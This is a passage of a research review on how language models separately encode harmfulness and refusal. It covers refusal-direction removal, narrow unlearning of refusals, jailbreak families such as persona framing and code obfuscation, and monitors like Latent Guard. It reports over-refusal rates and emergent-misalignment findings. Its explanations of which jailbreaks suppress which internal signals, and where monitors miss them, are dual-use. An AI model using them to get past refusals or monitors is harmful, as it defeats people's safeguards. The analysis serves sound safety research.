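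In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to tell the two apart by comparing a chat model's activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt. These positions differ because a few fixed tokens follow the instruction to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. The model has already processed the complete instruction at both positions.

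At each position, they first located two groups: harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it accepted. Then they checked which group the exceptions resembled, as Zhao and colleagues describe:

- At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model accepted tended to lie closer to the other harmful requests. Harmless requests that it refused lay closer to the harmless ones.
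- At the end of the prompt, this was reversed. Accepted harmful requests lay closer to the accepted harmless requests, and refused harmless requests lay closer to the refused harmful ones.

The first position thus seems to reflect whether a request is harmful, and the second whether the model will refuse it.

At the second position, just before the model starts to write, its activations for a harmful request that it is about to answer look much like those for a harmless request. Likewise, its activations for a harmless request that it is about to refuse look much like those for a harmful one. The model probably hasn't come to see that harmless request as harmful, so this position more likely carries mainly the decision to answer or refuse. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model has stopped registering harm in the requests it answers. The model can also still draw on its activations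 at the earlier position while it writes, although the clustering doesn't show whether it does.

These were also requests that intact models had accepted, so they may have been milder or more ambiguous than the ones the models refused. The result shows that a model can accept a request it registers as harmful, but a model without its refusal direction could behave differently.

How well such a model still recognizes harm probably depends partly on how much the refusal and harmfulness directions overlap. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues measured a cosine of only about 0.1 between them. By the earlier formula for overlapping directions, deleting one would leave 99% of the other's squared length. In GPT-OSS, Reblitz-Richardson measured a cosine of 0.16 between harmfulness and the later refusal signal. But when both directions came from the end of the instruction and from overlapping sets of examples,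 the cosine was 0.977, so deleting one would leave less than 5% of the other's squared length. A refusal direction may therefore contain very little of the harmfulness signal or nearly all of it, depending on where it came from.

### The reply-inversion test

Adding either direction to a harmless request can make a model refuse, so counting refusals doesn't show whether the two directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues designed a test in which the directions should have opposite effects. After the request, they ask the model whether the request could cause harm. The model has to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not.

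In ordinary conversation, a harmful request leads to a refusal. In this test it calls for the agreeable word, and a harmless request calls for the word that sounds like a refusal. Making a harmless request seem more harmful should therefore change "No" to "Certainly", whereas simply making the model more inclined to refuse should leave the answer at "No". Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

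| Request | No edit | Edit along the harm direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| To make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| To make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

In the bottom-right answer, adding the refusal direction made the model say that a request to make a bomb could *not* cause harm. If the direction represented harmfulness, adding it should have made "Certainly" even more likely. The direction seems instead to favour words that express refusal, whatever the question.

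This also suggests another reading of the answer about yoga. The added direction may have made the model begin a refusal, which it then completed with the kind of reason refusals usually give, without ever registering yoga as dangerous. "No" is also a direct answer to the question in this test, so the direction may have more to do with the wording of refusals than with a decision to decline.

The evidence that the harm direction changes what a model judges to be harmful is less consistent across models, and is stronger for Qwen 2.5 than for Llama 3.1. In a similar test by Reblitz-Richardson, adding the direction reversed 33% of the replies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and, at first, 23% of Llama 3.1's. But in a stricter version that also tried random directions of the same size, the harm direction reversed none of Llama's replies and pushed them slightly toward "safe".

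### Changes to answers unrelated to harm

If the refusal direction favours certain words, removing it could affect conversations unrelated to harm. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found such an effect in a test of whether models notice changes to their own activations. The researchers inserted the representation of a concept, such as bread, while the model was running, then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

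An ordinary Gemma 3 model reported a thought in 10.8% of trials in which researchers had injected one. With refusal removed, it did so in 63.8%. It also named the right concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%. Results were similar in four other models.

Part of the change could come from the tendency to say "No" that appeared in the reply-inversion test. A model less inclined to say "No" will report more injected thoughts, whether or not there are any. But this can't explain most of the effect, because false reports rose only from zero to 7.3%. The researchers suggest that training taught the models to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that this denial works partly like a refusal. When they trained models to affirm such states, without removing the refusal direction, detection also improved substantially.

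Removing the refusal direction therefore removes more than the model's refusal of harmful requests. The ordinary model could evidently detect more injections than it reported, and a learned habit of denial suppressed many of the reports.

### Moral content after the removal

Reblitz-Richardson also checked what the models could still do without refusal. One test used a linear classifier on the models' activations to distinguish neutral sentences from ones with moral content, such as a story in which someone returns extra change to a cashier. The classifier was 100% accurate in OLMo, Qwen and Llama, both before and after refusal was removed.

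That result is only weakly reassuring because the test is very easy. In OLMo, the same kind of classifier scored 100% at all 25 training stages that Reblitz-Richardson examined, including early in pretraining. Since even a partly trained model passes perfectly, the test would probably miss moderate damage.

In a harder test, the models chose between two moral judgements in each of 48 scenarios. After the removal, OLMo's accuracy went from 75% to 79% and Qwen's from 87.5% to 81.2%, changes no larger than those from random edits. In a separate run with other requests, OLMo's refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, and its accuracy on moral judgements again barely changed (73% versus 75%).

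Llama's accuracy, by contrast, fell from 75% to 60.4%, while removing random directions of the same size left it at about 75%. A weaker version of the edit lowered accuracy by eight points even though the model still refused 90% of harmful requests. In Llama, the refusal direction evidently carries something the model also uses for moral judgement.

Reblitz-Richardson copied part of the activations from one request to another closely matched one, using pairs such as a request about embezzling an employer's money and one about managing it honestly, then measured how much of the full effect on refusal this reproduced. In OLMo, copying sixteen directions that carry moral content reproduced 66% of the effect on moral judgement but only 24% of the effect on refusal. Copying the harm direction alone reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal. In Llama, moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect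 on refusal and 79% of that on judgement.

OLMo's refusals thus seem to depend on a narrow signal of harm and on other things outside the moral directions, while Llama's seem to depend much more broadly on moral content. This would explain why removing refusal damages moral judgement only in Llama. However, the OLMo evidence comes from only 42 pairs, and in a related comparison the gap between judgement and refusal was small enough to be due to chance.

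OLMo's training history helps explain why refusal and recognition can be separated. The moral directions were almost fully in place by the end of pretraining (a cosine of 0.999 with their final pretraining form), and later training rotated them by about 40 degrees. The refusal direction had only a weak forerunner in the pretrained model (a cosine of 0.155), so removing refusal mostly undoes what later training added. This fits the earlier suggestion that refusal comes from dedicated examples and recognition largely from ordinary text.

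Moral content is still only indirect evidence of recognition. A model could classify keeping the extra change as wrong but fail to detect the danger in a technical question about a pathogen. In GPT-OSS, more than four-fifths of the harm direction lay outside the moral directions. Even before any removal, OLMo complied about as often when it registered the moral content of a request (77%) as when it didn't (73%).

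Zhao and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they measured how models internally represent harmfulness itself. Further training that taught models to accept harmful requests changed this representation very little, so the models answered requests that they still represented as harmful. Deleting a direction is a different kind of removal, and the result may not carry over to it.

### Deleting a harm direction instead

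What happens if someone removes the signal of harm and leaves refusal alone? Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, tried this. They had found that a harmful prompt moves steadily further along a harm direction as it passes through the model's layers, while a harmless prompt shows no steady movement. To test whether this signal affects refusal, they deleted the direction at one layer and gave the models 200 jailbreak prompts that they would normally refuse:

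| Harm direction deleted | Llama 3.1 refused | OLMo 2 refused |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 94.5% | 93.0% |
| At an early layer | 89.0% | 90.5% |
| At a middle layer | 61.0% | 58.5% |
| At a late layer | 88.0% | 86.5% |

The outputs remained coherent, so the drop from about 94% to 60% was not caused by the models breaking down. The pattern across layers resembles the invented example with three coordinates, where deleting the harm coordinate prevented refusal only if it happened before the model copied harm into the refusal coordinate. At an early layer, there is little of the signal to delete, and later layers can still build it. By a late layer, earlier layers have presumably already determined whether the model refuses.

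In the invented example, deleting the harm signal at the right moment removed refusal entirely, but these models still refused about 60% of the prompts. Later layers may have restored the signal from information elsewhere in the activations, or refusal may also depend on other signals.

When Reblitz-Richardson similarly deleted the *refusal* direction at just one layer of OLMo 3, refusals rose from 62% to 78%. Of the 100 requests, the model started refusing 33 and stopped refusing 17. Deleting random directions changed none of its decisions. So the smaller effect of Mohammad and Bayazıt's deletion of the harm direction doesn't show that harm matters less to refusal than the refusal direction does, because their edit was less thorough than the ones that removed refusal completely.

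Mohammad and Bayazıt measured only refusals, so their results fit two explanations. The models that answered may no longer have recognised that the prompts were harmful, or they may have recognised it somewhere else, without the part of the signal that sets off a refusal.

The direction they deleted may also represent more than harm. They derived it from the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations reflect the coming response more than the harmfulness of the request. Since a chat model refuses most harmful prompts, a direction that separates harmful from safe prompts at that position could partly be a refusal direction. If so, some of the fall in refusals might have little to do with recognizing harm.

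The reply-inversion test comes closest to showing that an edit can change recognition itself. Reversing the harm direction made a model answer that a request to make a bomb could not cause harm. But reversal pushes the activations to the opposite side, a stronger change than deletion, and adding the refusal direction also produced "No". The harm direction also changed "No" to "Certainly" for the cake request, which is cleaner evidence that it affects the model's judgement, because the refusal direction doesn't cause that change.

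A better experiment would delete the harm direction, keep only the requests that the model then answers, and ask the model whether they are harmful. It would also apply a classifier, trained on other examples, to the activations at the end of the instruction. If both the model and the classifier missed the harm while the answers stayed coherent, the evidence that the model had stopped recognizing harm would be much stronger.

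### Latent Guard

If a model answers harmful requests but its activations still distinguish them from harmless ones, a monitor can use that signal. Zhao and colleagues built one called *Latent Guard*, which doesn't depend on whether the model refuses. It checks whether the activations at the end of the user's instruction lie closer to the model's activations for harmful requests or for harmless ones.

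Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, a separate moderation model, on requests that had got past a model's refusals. In one of Latent Guard's best results, on prompts that used persuasion on a Qwen2 model, it was right 75% of the time and Llama Guard 3 was right 17.8% of the time. Across jailbreak types, they describe its performance as comparable or better. Latent Guard was also good at identifying harmless requests that a model had wrongly refused.

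The monitor's 75% result also suggests that the model often recognized the harm in requests it answered, because its activations still placed those requests among the harmful ones. In the other 25%, the model may have missed the harm, or the simple monitor, which only compares distances, may have made an error. Some jailbreaks do weaken the harmfulness signal as well as the refusal signal.

Latent Guard also kept working after further training taught models to accept harmful requests, according to the abstract of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. A developer whose model accidentally loses its refusals, for instance through training on an unrelated task, might therefore still be able to block harmful requests with Latent Guard. It would be less useful if an edit removed the harm signal before the monitor could read it.

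The position a monitor reads could matter a great deal. At the end of the prompt, a monitor that compares distances in the same way would tend to group accepted harmful requests with harmless ones, and so miss the same requests the model had failed to refuse.

A trained monitor may do better there. Mohammad and Bayazıt's detector, HERALD, reads the last token at every layer and tracks how the harm signal develops. On a set of jailbreak prompts, it scored 98.4 out of 100 on a measure that counts both missed harms and false alarms, compared with 96.9 for the best separate moderation model. But HERALD was reading an OLMo 2 model that could still refuse. If that model refused most of the harmful prompts, HERALD could have scored well partly by detecting the coming refusal, a signal that would be missing from a model with refusal removed.

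## Unlearning refusal in one subject only

The experiments on the refusal direction tried to remove refusal altogether, but a developer often wants to remove it in only one subject. A hospital's assistant has to discuss overdoses and a security team's has to discuss break-ins, while neither needs to help with fraud.

Some models refuse a lot of legitimate work. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports refusals on five of eight medical benchmarks, at rates from 8.0% to 99.4%. Many of these refusals were on basic science from medical exams. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), models refused 12.2% of 2,390 requests from people defending computer systems in an authorised competition. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained a word such as "exploit" and 11.2% of equivalent requests without such words. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4-Cyber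 model for vetted security pros* (2026), OpenAI now offers approved security professionals a model that refuses fewer of their requests.

### How far the loss spreads

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether a model can lose its refusals in one subject and keep them in others. They took two small open models, Mistral and Qwen 2.5, and trained each to make its own refusals in one subject less probable. The training didn't include any answers to give instead, so it removed one handling without choosing a destination. They did this once for cybersecurity and once for "safety", which here means physical safety, and then measured refusal in seven subjects. These are the scores for Mistral, where 100 means that it refused everything:

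| Subject | Original model | Cybersecurity refusals unlearned | Safety refusals unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67 | 6 | 10 |
| Safety | 94 | 64 | 36.55 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99 | 96.5 |
| Medical and legal | 45.83 | 39.58 | 16.67 |
| Privacy | 28 | 28 | 9.5 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 23.68 | 16.67 |

Unlearning cybersecurity refusals also removed almost a third of the model's safety refusals, but had little other effect. Unlearning safety refusals did much wider damage. It removed 85% of the untargeted cybersecurity refusals, but only 61% of the safety refusals.

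The cybersecurity requests in the second column now go somewhere new, as photographs of automobiles did after a classifier lost the automobile class. The safety requests in the same column are different. The training didn't include them, but the model still lost part of its ability to handle them, much as an image generator drew other spaniels badly after researchers erased the springer.

The scores don't show what the model did with these neighbouring requests instead of refusing. It probably hadn't broken down, since its general knowledge score barely moved, from just over 59% to 59.4% after the cybersecurity removal and 58.0% after the safety removal. But Mushtaq and colleagues had chosen versions of the models that kept most of their general knowledge.

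Qwen kept more of its other refusals after unlearning those for cybersecurity. Its refusal score for cybersecurity fell from 93 to 10, but its safety score fell only from 98 to 91, and the largest drop outside cybersecurity was about ten points, for sensitive content. Unlearning safety refusals again weakened refusals in several other subjects. The safety score fell from 98 to 18.27, cybersecurity from 93 to 13, bias from 100 to 62 and toxicity from 100 to 71.

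Qwen's refusals of *harmless* prompts also fell, from 51.5 to 10.5. An over-cautious assistant needs that improvement, but Qwen also lost most of its cybersecurity refusals. Both changes make sense if the training weakened a general readiness to refuse, rather than anything specific to physical safety. Mistral's refusals of harmless prompts fell less, from 42 to 34.5, and after the cybersecurity removal they rose slightly, to 44.5.

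### What the scores count

A first, weaker attempt to unlearn Qwen's safety refusals failed. When asked about putting a fork in a wall socket, the original model warned against it, while the trained model produced a web server's error message, "403 Forbidden". The trained model answered a similar question with a short program that returns "False". Training had moved some of the probability from refusals in ordinary sentences to refusals written as code. Similarly, the model that had supposedly forgotten an author's language still gave it in a shorter sentence.

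These examples also show that some "refusals" in the safety subject are good advice. The judge, another language model, counted any deflection, and any harmless answer to a harmful question, as a refusal.

The bias and toxicity scores are different in kind because the judge looked for biased or toxic content. A typical bias question describes two people of different religions near a crime scene and asks which of them did it, when the fair answer is that nobody can tell. Mistral's fall from 96.5 to 39.5 therefore means it gave many more biased answers, which is arguably worse than answering questions it used to decline.

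But "nobody can tell" is close to a refusal. If the training made the model less likely to say it can't answer, it would have to pick one of the two people, even if its view of either religion hadn't changed. Removing the refusal direction had a similar side effect in the experiments on injected thoughts, where models stopped denying that they noticed anything.

### Overlap as a predictor

Mushtaq and colleagues suggest that refusals spread between subjects because a model's early layers represent those subjects in overlapping ways. To check this, they computed one direction for cybersecurity and another for safety from the original Mistral model's fifth-layer activations, then measured how closely prompts from the other subjects lined up with each. The cybersecurity direction was most similar to safety prompts, while the safety direction overlapped with every other subject, and the damage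 followed the same pattern.

This is weak evidence, because it compares only two removals. The safety prompts came from several public collections and may have been more varied than the cybersecurity prompts. Unlearning a more varied set of refusals could do wider damage regardless of the overlap. The model could also process the prompts similarly for reasons unrelated to refusal, such as their phrasing. A better test would unlearn refusal in each of the seven subjects in turn, giving 42 pairs of target and neighbour, and predict the damage to each neighbour in advance.

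Subjects may be the wrong units for unlearning refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that directions for different kinds of refusal mainly follow the reason for refusing, which researchers can change while keeping the topic fixed. A model might therefore group a medical question with a legal one because it declines both for the same reason. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) confirms that a model's signals of harm differ somewhat by category, but a researcher's categories may not match the ones that matter for refusal.

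### Restoring refusals elsewhere

To repair the damage, Mushtaq and colleagues repeated the unlearning of safety refusals while also training the model on a retain set, which contained refusals from the other subjects and ordinary answers to harmless requests.

In Mistral, cybersecurity and bias had each lost 57 points. With the retain set, cybersecurity finished at 69.5, slightly above its original 67, but bias reached only 56.5, compared with 96.5 originally. Scores on medical and legal questions recovered about a third of their loss. Safety stayed low, at 40.86, so using the retain set didn't undo much of the intended removal. In Qwen, cybersecurity recovered to 55 and bias to 70, both far below their original scores.

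Mushtaq and colleagues also trained a comparison model on harmful answers instead of against refusals. Its losses spread in much the same way, but the retain set reversed more of them. In Mistral, the bias score returned to 96 and cybersecurity rose to 99, while safety stayed at 27.71. One possible explanation is that training on harmful answers teaches the model a specific response to the targeted requests. Training that only makes refusals less likely can do the same to every response that resembles one, including the cautious answers that the bias questions call for.

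A retain set also covers only the subjects that someone thought to include. If a model had lost its refusals about biological weapons, for example, the retain set's refusals about privacy might or might not restore them, and these seven scores wouldn't show the loss. Designers of image generators have the same difficulty with lists of protected concepts.

### Attempts in 2026

Later experiments show that the spread varies a great deal between models. Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, deleted a refusal direction for cybersecurity from 24 open models. They work for a security company that wants such a model for authorised testing. Some models lost refusals in every subject, and others hardly changed. The most selective result came from Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights, which had refused all the harmful requests in one test:

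| Subject | Refused after the removal |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 7% |
| Privacy violation | 44% |
| Illegal goods | 56% |
| Violence | 75% |
| Misinformation | 88% |
| Explicit content | 100% |

A model can lose nearly all its refusals in one subject and keep many of the others, though this one also lost more than half of its privacy refusals. The result was less clear-cut on a second set of prompts, where cybercrime refusals fell from 88% to 51% and misinformation refusals from 98% to 74%.

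Hadetskyi and colleagues also provide a partial test of the overlap explanation. They computed a separate refusal direction for each subject in five of the models. Cybersecurity was the most distinct, with cosines of 0.56–0.70 to the others, compared with 0.94 between violence and illegal goods. If only overlap mattered, cybersecurity should have lost the most refusals. But across all 24 models, misinformation lost 22.3 percentage points on average and cybercrime only 15.5. They suggest that refusals are easier to remove in some subjects than in others. A neighbouring subject's loss could then depend both on how firmly the model refuses that subject and on its overlap with the target.

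Hinkley and Najafirad (2026), in *Residual Paving*, found that the hard part can be deciding which requests an edit should affect. They targeted a chosen set of requests rather than a subject, and specified a safe reframing of each request as the destination. In a small Gemma model, refusals in the set fell from 88.6% to 4.0%, but refusals of other harmful requests also fell, from 81.6% to 65.3%. When the researchers told the system which requests belonged to the set, refusals in the set fell to 0.2% and refusals of the others stayed at 81.6%, because the edit didn't affect them. Better sorting would therefore prevent most of the damage, though the edit could still do harm if it reached the wrong request.

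Increasing refusal in one subject can also increase it in others. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, edited a Llama model to refuse more requests about crime. Its refusal rate on two general collections of harmful requests rose from 84.5% to 100% and from 75.0% to 95.2%. Some of those requests concern crime, so not all of the increase is a side effect. But Kasliwal and colleagues also found that many of the same components are behind refusal across different categories of harm, which would explain why changing one category affects others.

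Training an over-cautious assistant to answer the harmless questions it refuses can make it less safe, but it doesn't have to. In *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), training on harmless answers damaged a Llama model's safety more when the prompts were ones it tended to refuse. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), a method called GOAL made three models answer more harmless prompts without substantially weakening their refusal of harmful ones. GOAL came first or joint first in 13 of 15 comparisons.

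### Lost refusals and "emergent misalignment"

Mushtaq and colleagues call the spread of lost refusals *emergent misalignment*. Other researchers introduced that term for a more serious problem, in which a model trained to write insecure code began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, count a response as misaligned if it shows malicious intent toward people or promotes illegal or unethical acts. In one of their examples, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly. A model that merely refuses less gives harmful help when someone requests it, but this user hadn't asked for a crime.

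The same OpenAI researchers tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse. It scored 7% for misalignment, all from a few narrow areas, and showed no general malice. Training on incorrect advice made both it and the ordinary version broadly misaligned, to about the same degree. A model can therefore lack refusals without being misaligned in this sense, so a low refusal score doesn't show harmful intent.

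To justify the term, Mushtaq and colleagues would need to show that their models volunteer harmful suggestions in answer to ordinary questions. The biased answers come closest, but they were answers to questions that prompt the model to accuse someone. Asking the models about themselves wouldn't settle the matter, because Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* that some misaligned models produce harmful output while describing themselves as aligned.

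A low refusal score also doesn't show that a model has stopped recognising harm. When a user asked the unlearned Qwen model how to make a bomb, it confused the device with something involving nail polish remover and described a "fun and easy DIY project". The model may have detected the danger and still continued in the style of a craft website, even though the answer reads as if it treated the request as benign. Nobody checked its activations.

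Evidence from other kinds of training is mixed. Zhao and colleagues found that training models to accept harmful requests barely changed how they represented harm. But Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) report in *GRP-Obliteration* that training on one mild subject raised one model's harmful compliance from 13% to 93% across 44 categories, and lowered another model's average harmfulness rating for requests from 7.97 to 5.96 out of 9. However, a rating is itself a response, so it may not show how the model represents harm, and 5.96 is still well above harmless.

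*RefusalGuard* (2026) looks inside a model and finds that after training on harmful examples, harmful requests activate safety-related directions less and less, but those directions concern refusal rather than harm itself.

Mushtaq and colleagues leave the comparison of internal states before and after unlearning to future work. Mistral stopped refusing cybersecurity requests when it lost its safety refusals, and without this comparison nobody can tell whether it still represents those requests as harmful.

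## Jailbreak prompts that change how a request is read

A jailbreak changes the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. The model can still refuse, but the request no longer triggers a refusal.

Jailbreaks are relevant to removal because they show which internal states can lead a model to answer. If a model answers whenever its refusal signal is weak, even while it represents the request as harmful, a model without refusal will probably do the same. If some prompts make a model represent a harmful request as harmless, then it is at least possible for a model to handle harmful requests as if they were benign.

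### Three ways past refusal

In *HARC*, Chua and colleagues mapped three families of jailbreak in small versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Persona framing asks the model to play a character. Rewriting rephrases the request to resemble an innocent one. Code obfuscation hides the request in program code.

They read the harm signal at the end of the instruction and the refusal signal just after it, the two positions that Zhao, Huang and colleagues had used to separate them. For Llama, the successful jailbreaks looked like this:

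| Prompt | Harm signal | Refusal signal | Harm signal while answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| Plain harmful | active | active | strong |
| Persona framing | active | suppressed | strong |
| Rewriting | suppressed | active | strong |
| Code obfuscation | suppressed | suppressed | moderate |

Persona framing has roughly the effect that deleting the refusal direction is meant to have: the model registers harm but doesn't refuse. Code obfuscation resembles deleting the harm signal early, which in the invented three-coordinate example puts the harmful request next to the harmless one.

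Rewriting is harder to classify, and *HARC* is inconsistent about it. Its list of contributions states that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt, but its chart shows that direction active under rewriting. The abstract makes the weaker claim that attacks suppress either refusal or harmfulness. The appendix, which tracks the signals through all the layers, fits the abstract better. It describes rewriting as pushing the harm signal below that of harmless prompts and reports no matching loss of refusal in Llama.

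Llama answered even though its refusal signal was active, so the signal doesn't guarantee a refusal. Chua and colleagues argue that the prompt had already committed the model to complying, but that doesn't explain why the signal was active. It may have been too weak to stop the answer, or it may have appeared in a layer too late to matter.

The results for Qwen are less clear. The appendix first places persona framing and rewriting at moderate to high values on both signals, then states that rewriting makes the harm signal negative in both models. Only code obfuscation looks similar in Qwen and Llama, falling close to harmless prompts in both.

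### Harm, or the last word of the prompt?

Another reason for caution about this map is that a harm signal measured at the end of an instruction can depend mostly on the instruction's last token. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) computed a harm direction at that position in 75 small models. In 71 of them, the last token explained 97–99% of the variation in the harm signal between prompts.

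The likely cause is a difference in how the example instructions ended. Of the harmful instructions used to find the direction, 84% ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. A direction computed from such examples can separate words from punctuation marks.

Chua and colleagues read the harm signal at the same position and drew their harmful requests from one of the same collections. Their models are larger and may not have the same problem, but the researchers don't report checking for it. Jailbreaks often change how a prompt ends, so some of the differences between families could come from the endings.

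The result for persona framing has independent support. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same grammatical form. They averaged the activations over the whole request, so the last token matters much less. They measured how much of the usual difference between the two requests remained inside a roleplay prompt, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

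In three models, when roleplay overcame a refusal, 0.75–0.80 of the difference remained at the request but only 0.09–0.14 where the answer begins. When the model refused despite the roleplay, 0.26–0.30 remained where the answer begins. The harm signal thus seems to fade between the request and the answer, and to fade more when the model complies.

The first figure is weaker evidence of recognition than it looks, because a harmful request and its harmless partner contain different words, which the model has to represent whether or not it judges them. The second figure has better support, because the researchers also edited the activations where the answer begins, without changing the prompt. Restoring the lost difference brought refusals back, in some settings for every request, but the researchers tested these edits on the same requests they had used to design them.

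Related edits also worked on new requests, but they were imprecise. One raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, can show a similar drop. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) finds that poorly aligned reasoning models have about as strong a refusal signal as well-aligned ones while thinking, but lose it just before the answer. Well-aligned models show little or no drop. This finding concerns the refusal signal, so it doesn't show whether the models also stop registering harm.

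### Recognition that comes too late

The last column of the table shows results for a second pair of directions, which Chua and colleagues computed in *HARC* from the first 32 tokens of the models' answers. Under rewriting, Llama's harm signal had not marked the request as harmful, but it was strong once Llama was writing the harmful answer. Under code obfuscation, the signal also returned, but more weakly.

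This makes sense because the answer's dangerous instructions give the model new evidence, even if the rewritten request looks like a question from a student.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. Models learn to begin with a refusal but are rarely trained to break off an answer they have started, so once a harmful answer is under way, the most probable next token usually continues it.

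The chart has two weaknesses. First, it uses the token where the signals peak for each family, so it shows that recognition occurs at some point but not that it lasts. Second, the harm direction comes from comparing harmful answers with harmless ones on unrelated subjects, such as books about Roman history, so a safe text about explosives might activate it too.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found late recognition, using a different method, in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*. They noticed that models sometimes end a harmful answer with a warning about it, so they paused models partway through an answer and measured how probable such a warning was at that point. It was generally more probable after harmful text than after harmless text.

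Using this as an alarm raised the share of jailbreaks that failed from 31.0% to 95.1% for a Qwen 2.5 model. But the alarm used a copy of the model trained to make the warning more probable after harmful text. The 95.1% therefore measures how well a trained monitor can work, and overstates what the original model registered without that training.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, studied models that were partway through a harmful answer. They inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and read the activations there. As the answer grew longer, harmful and harmless conversations became easier to tell apart at the marker but harder to tell apart at the last word the model had written. Simple classifiers using the activations at the marker distinguished the two with over 99.5% accuracy across many model families.

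So the text so far contains evidence of harm, but a model may not gather it in one place until something prompts it to start a new turn. That leaves some doubt about whether the model recognises harm during ordinary writing, or only could if it reviewed what it had written. In one DeepSeek model, the marker often failed to produce a refusal, yet the classifier still caught nearly all the harmful answers, so the information was present even when the model didn't act on it.

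### Whether the handling is benign

Benign handling requires that nothing registers the harm, and late recognition means that the verdict can change between the prompt and the answer.

Under persona framing, the model still represents the request as harmful while reading it. When a request is rewritten, the model may represent it as harmless at first and as harmful only once it starts answering. A monitor like Latent Guard, which checks only the end of the instruction, could therefore miss a rewritten request that a monitor of the answer would detect.

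Code obfuscation comes closest to being handled as benign. In their limitations section, Chua and colleagues describe it as fully benign to the model at both stages, but their chart shows a moderate harm signal during the answer, clearly different from the signal for harmless text. Whether that would trigger a monitor depends on the monitor's threshold, and they don't report how many harmless answers about code would also trigger it.

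They also describe a case they have not solved, in which a prompt hides the harm while the model processes it and nothing reveals the harm while the model generates its response. The model would then handle the request entirely as it handles benign ones.

### Training the two signals to occur together

If the model registers harm at some stage and fails to refuse, one remedy is to make recognition bring refusal with it. The training method in *HARC*, which has the same name, aims to do this. For a harmful prompt, it adds a penalty of

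max(0, 0.5 − *h*) + max(0, 0.5 − *r*)

where *h* and *r* are the cosines between the model's activations and the harm and refusal directions. The penalty disappears once both reach 0.5. As an invented example, a prompt with *h* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.1 has a penalty of 0.4, all of it for the missing refusal signal. For harmless prompts, the penalty pushes both signals down to zero or below. The method applies the same rule to the answer, which is meant to catch requests that the model recognises only while writing.

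The formula specifies both signals for harmful inputs and neither for harmless ones, but it doesn't compare the signals with each other. Any link between them has to emerge from this requirement. One apparently did, since the two directions became more alike in the layers that the method trained.

GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and Chua and colleagues rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1:

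| Jailbreak family | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 0.470 | 0.060 | 0.748 | 0.140 |
| Persuasion | 0.655 | 0.010 | 0.728 | 0.040 |
| Nested fiction | 0.245 | 0.010 | 0.637 | 0.010 |
| Code obfuscation | 0.350 | 0.290 | 0.417 | 0.340 |
| Average | 0.430 | 0.092 | 0.632 | 0.133 |

The average rating fell 4.67-fold for Llama and 4.75-fold for Qwen. *HARC* calls these reductions in attack success, but the share of attacks that succeeded may have fallen by a different factor. This test did not include the persona prompts from the earlier map.

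Part of the improvement comes from the ordinary refusal training that the method includes. On three of the four families, refusal training with a safeguard for harmless answers reduced Llama's average from 0.492 to 0.233, and adding the penalties on the two signals reduced it to 0.120. Qwen's average fell from 0.631 to 0.400, and then to 0.173.

Results on code obfuscation barely improved. Chua and colleagues say the method can only strengthen a signal that already exists, so it has almost nothing to strengthen in a prompt with neither signal. That doesn't fit their formula, which gives such a prompt a larger penalty than one missing only one signal. A simpler explanation is that the training data contained few or no prompts of this kind, so the penalty rarely applied to them.

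The effect on over-refusal depends on the size of the model. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, HARC reduced refusals from 10.9% to 3.5% in the small Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% in the small Qwen. Ordinary refusal training on the same data raised them to 23.9% in Llama and 33.9% in Qwen. On a second test, CoCoNot, refusals with HARC rose slightly in Llama, from 7.4% to 8.1%, and fell in Qwen, from 9.4% to 4.2%.

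In models about ten times larger, over-refusal rose on both tests. The biggest increase was on CoCoNot in the large Qwen model, from 2.7% to 14.8%. Chua and colleagues call these results close to the original, which understates the increase.

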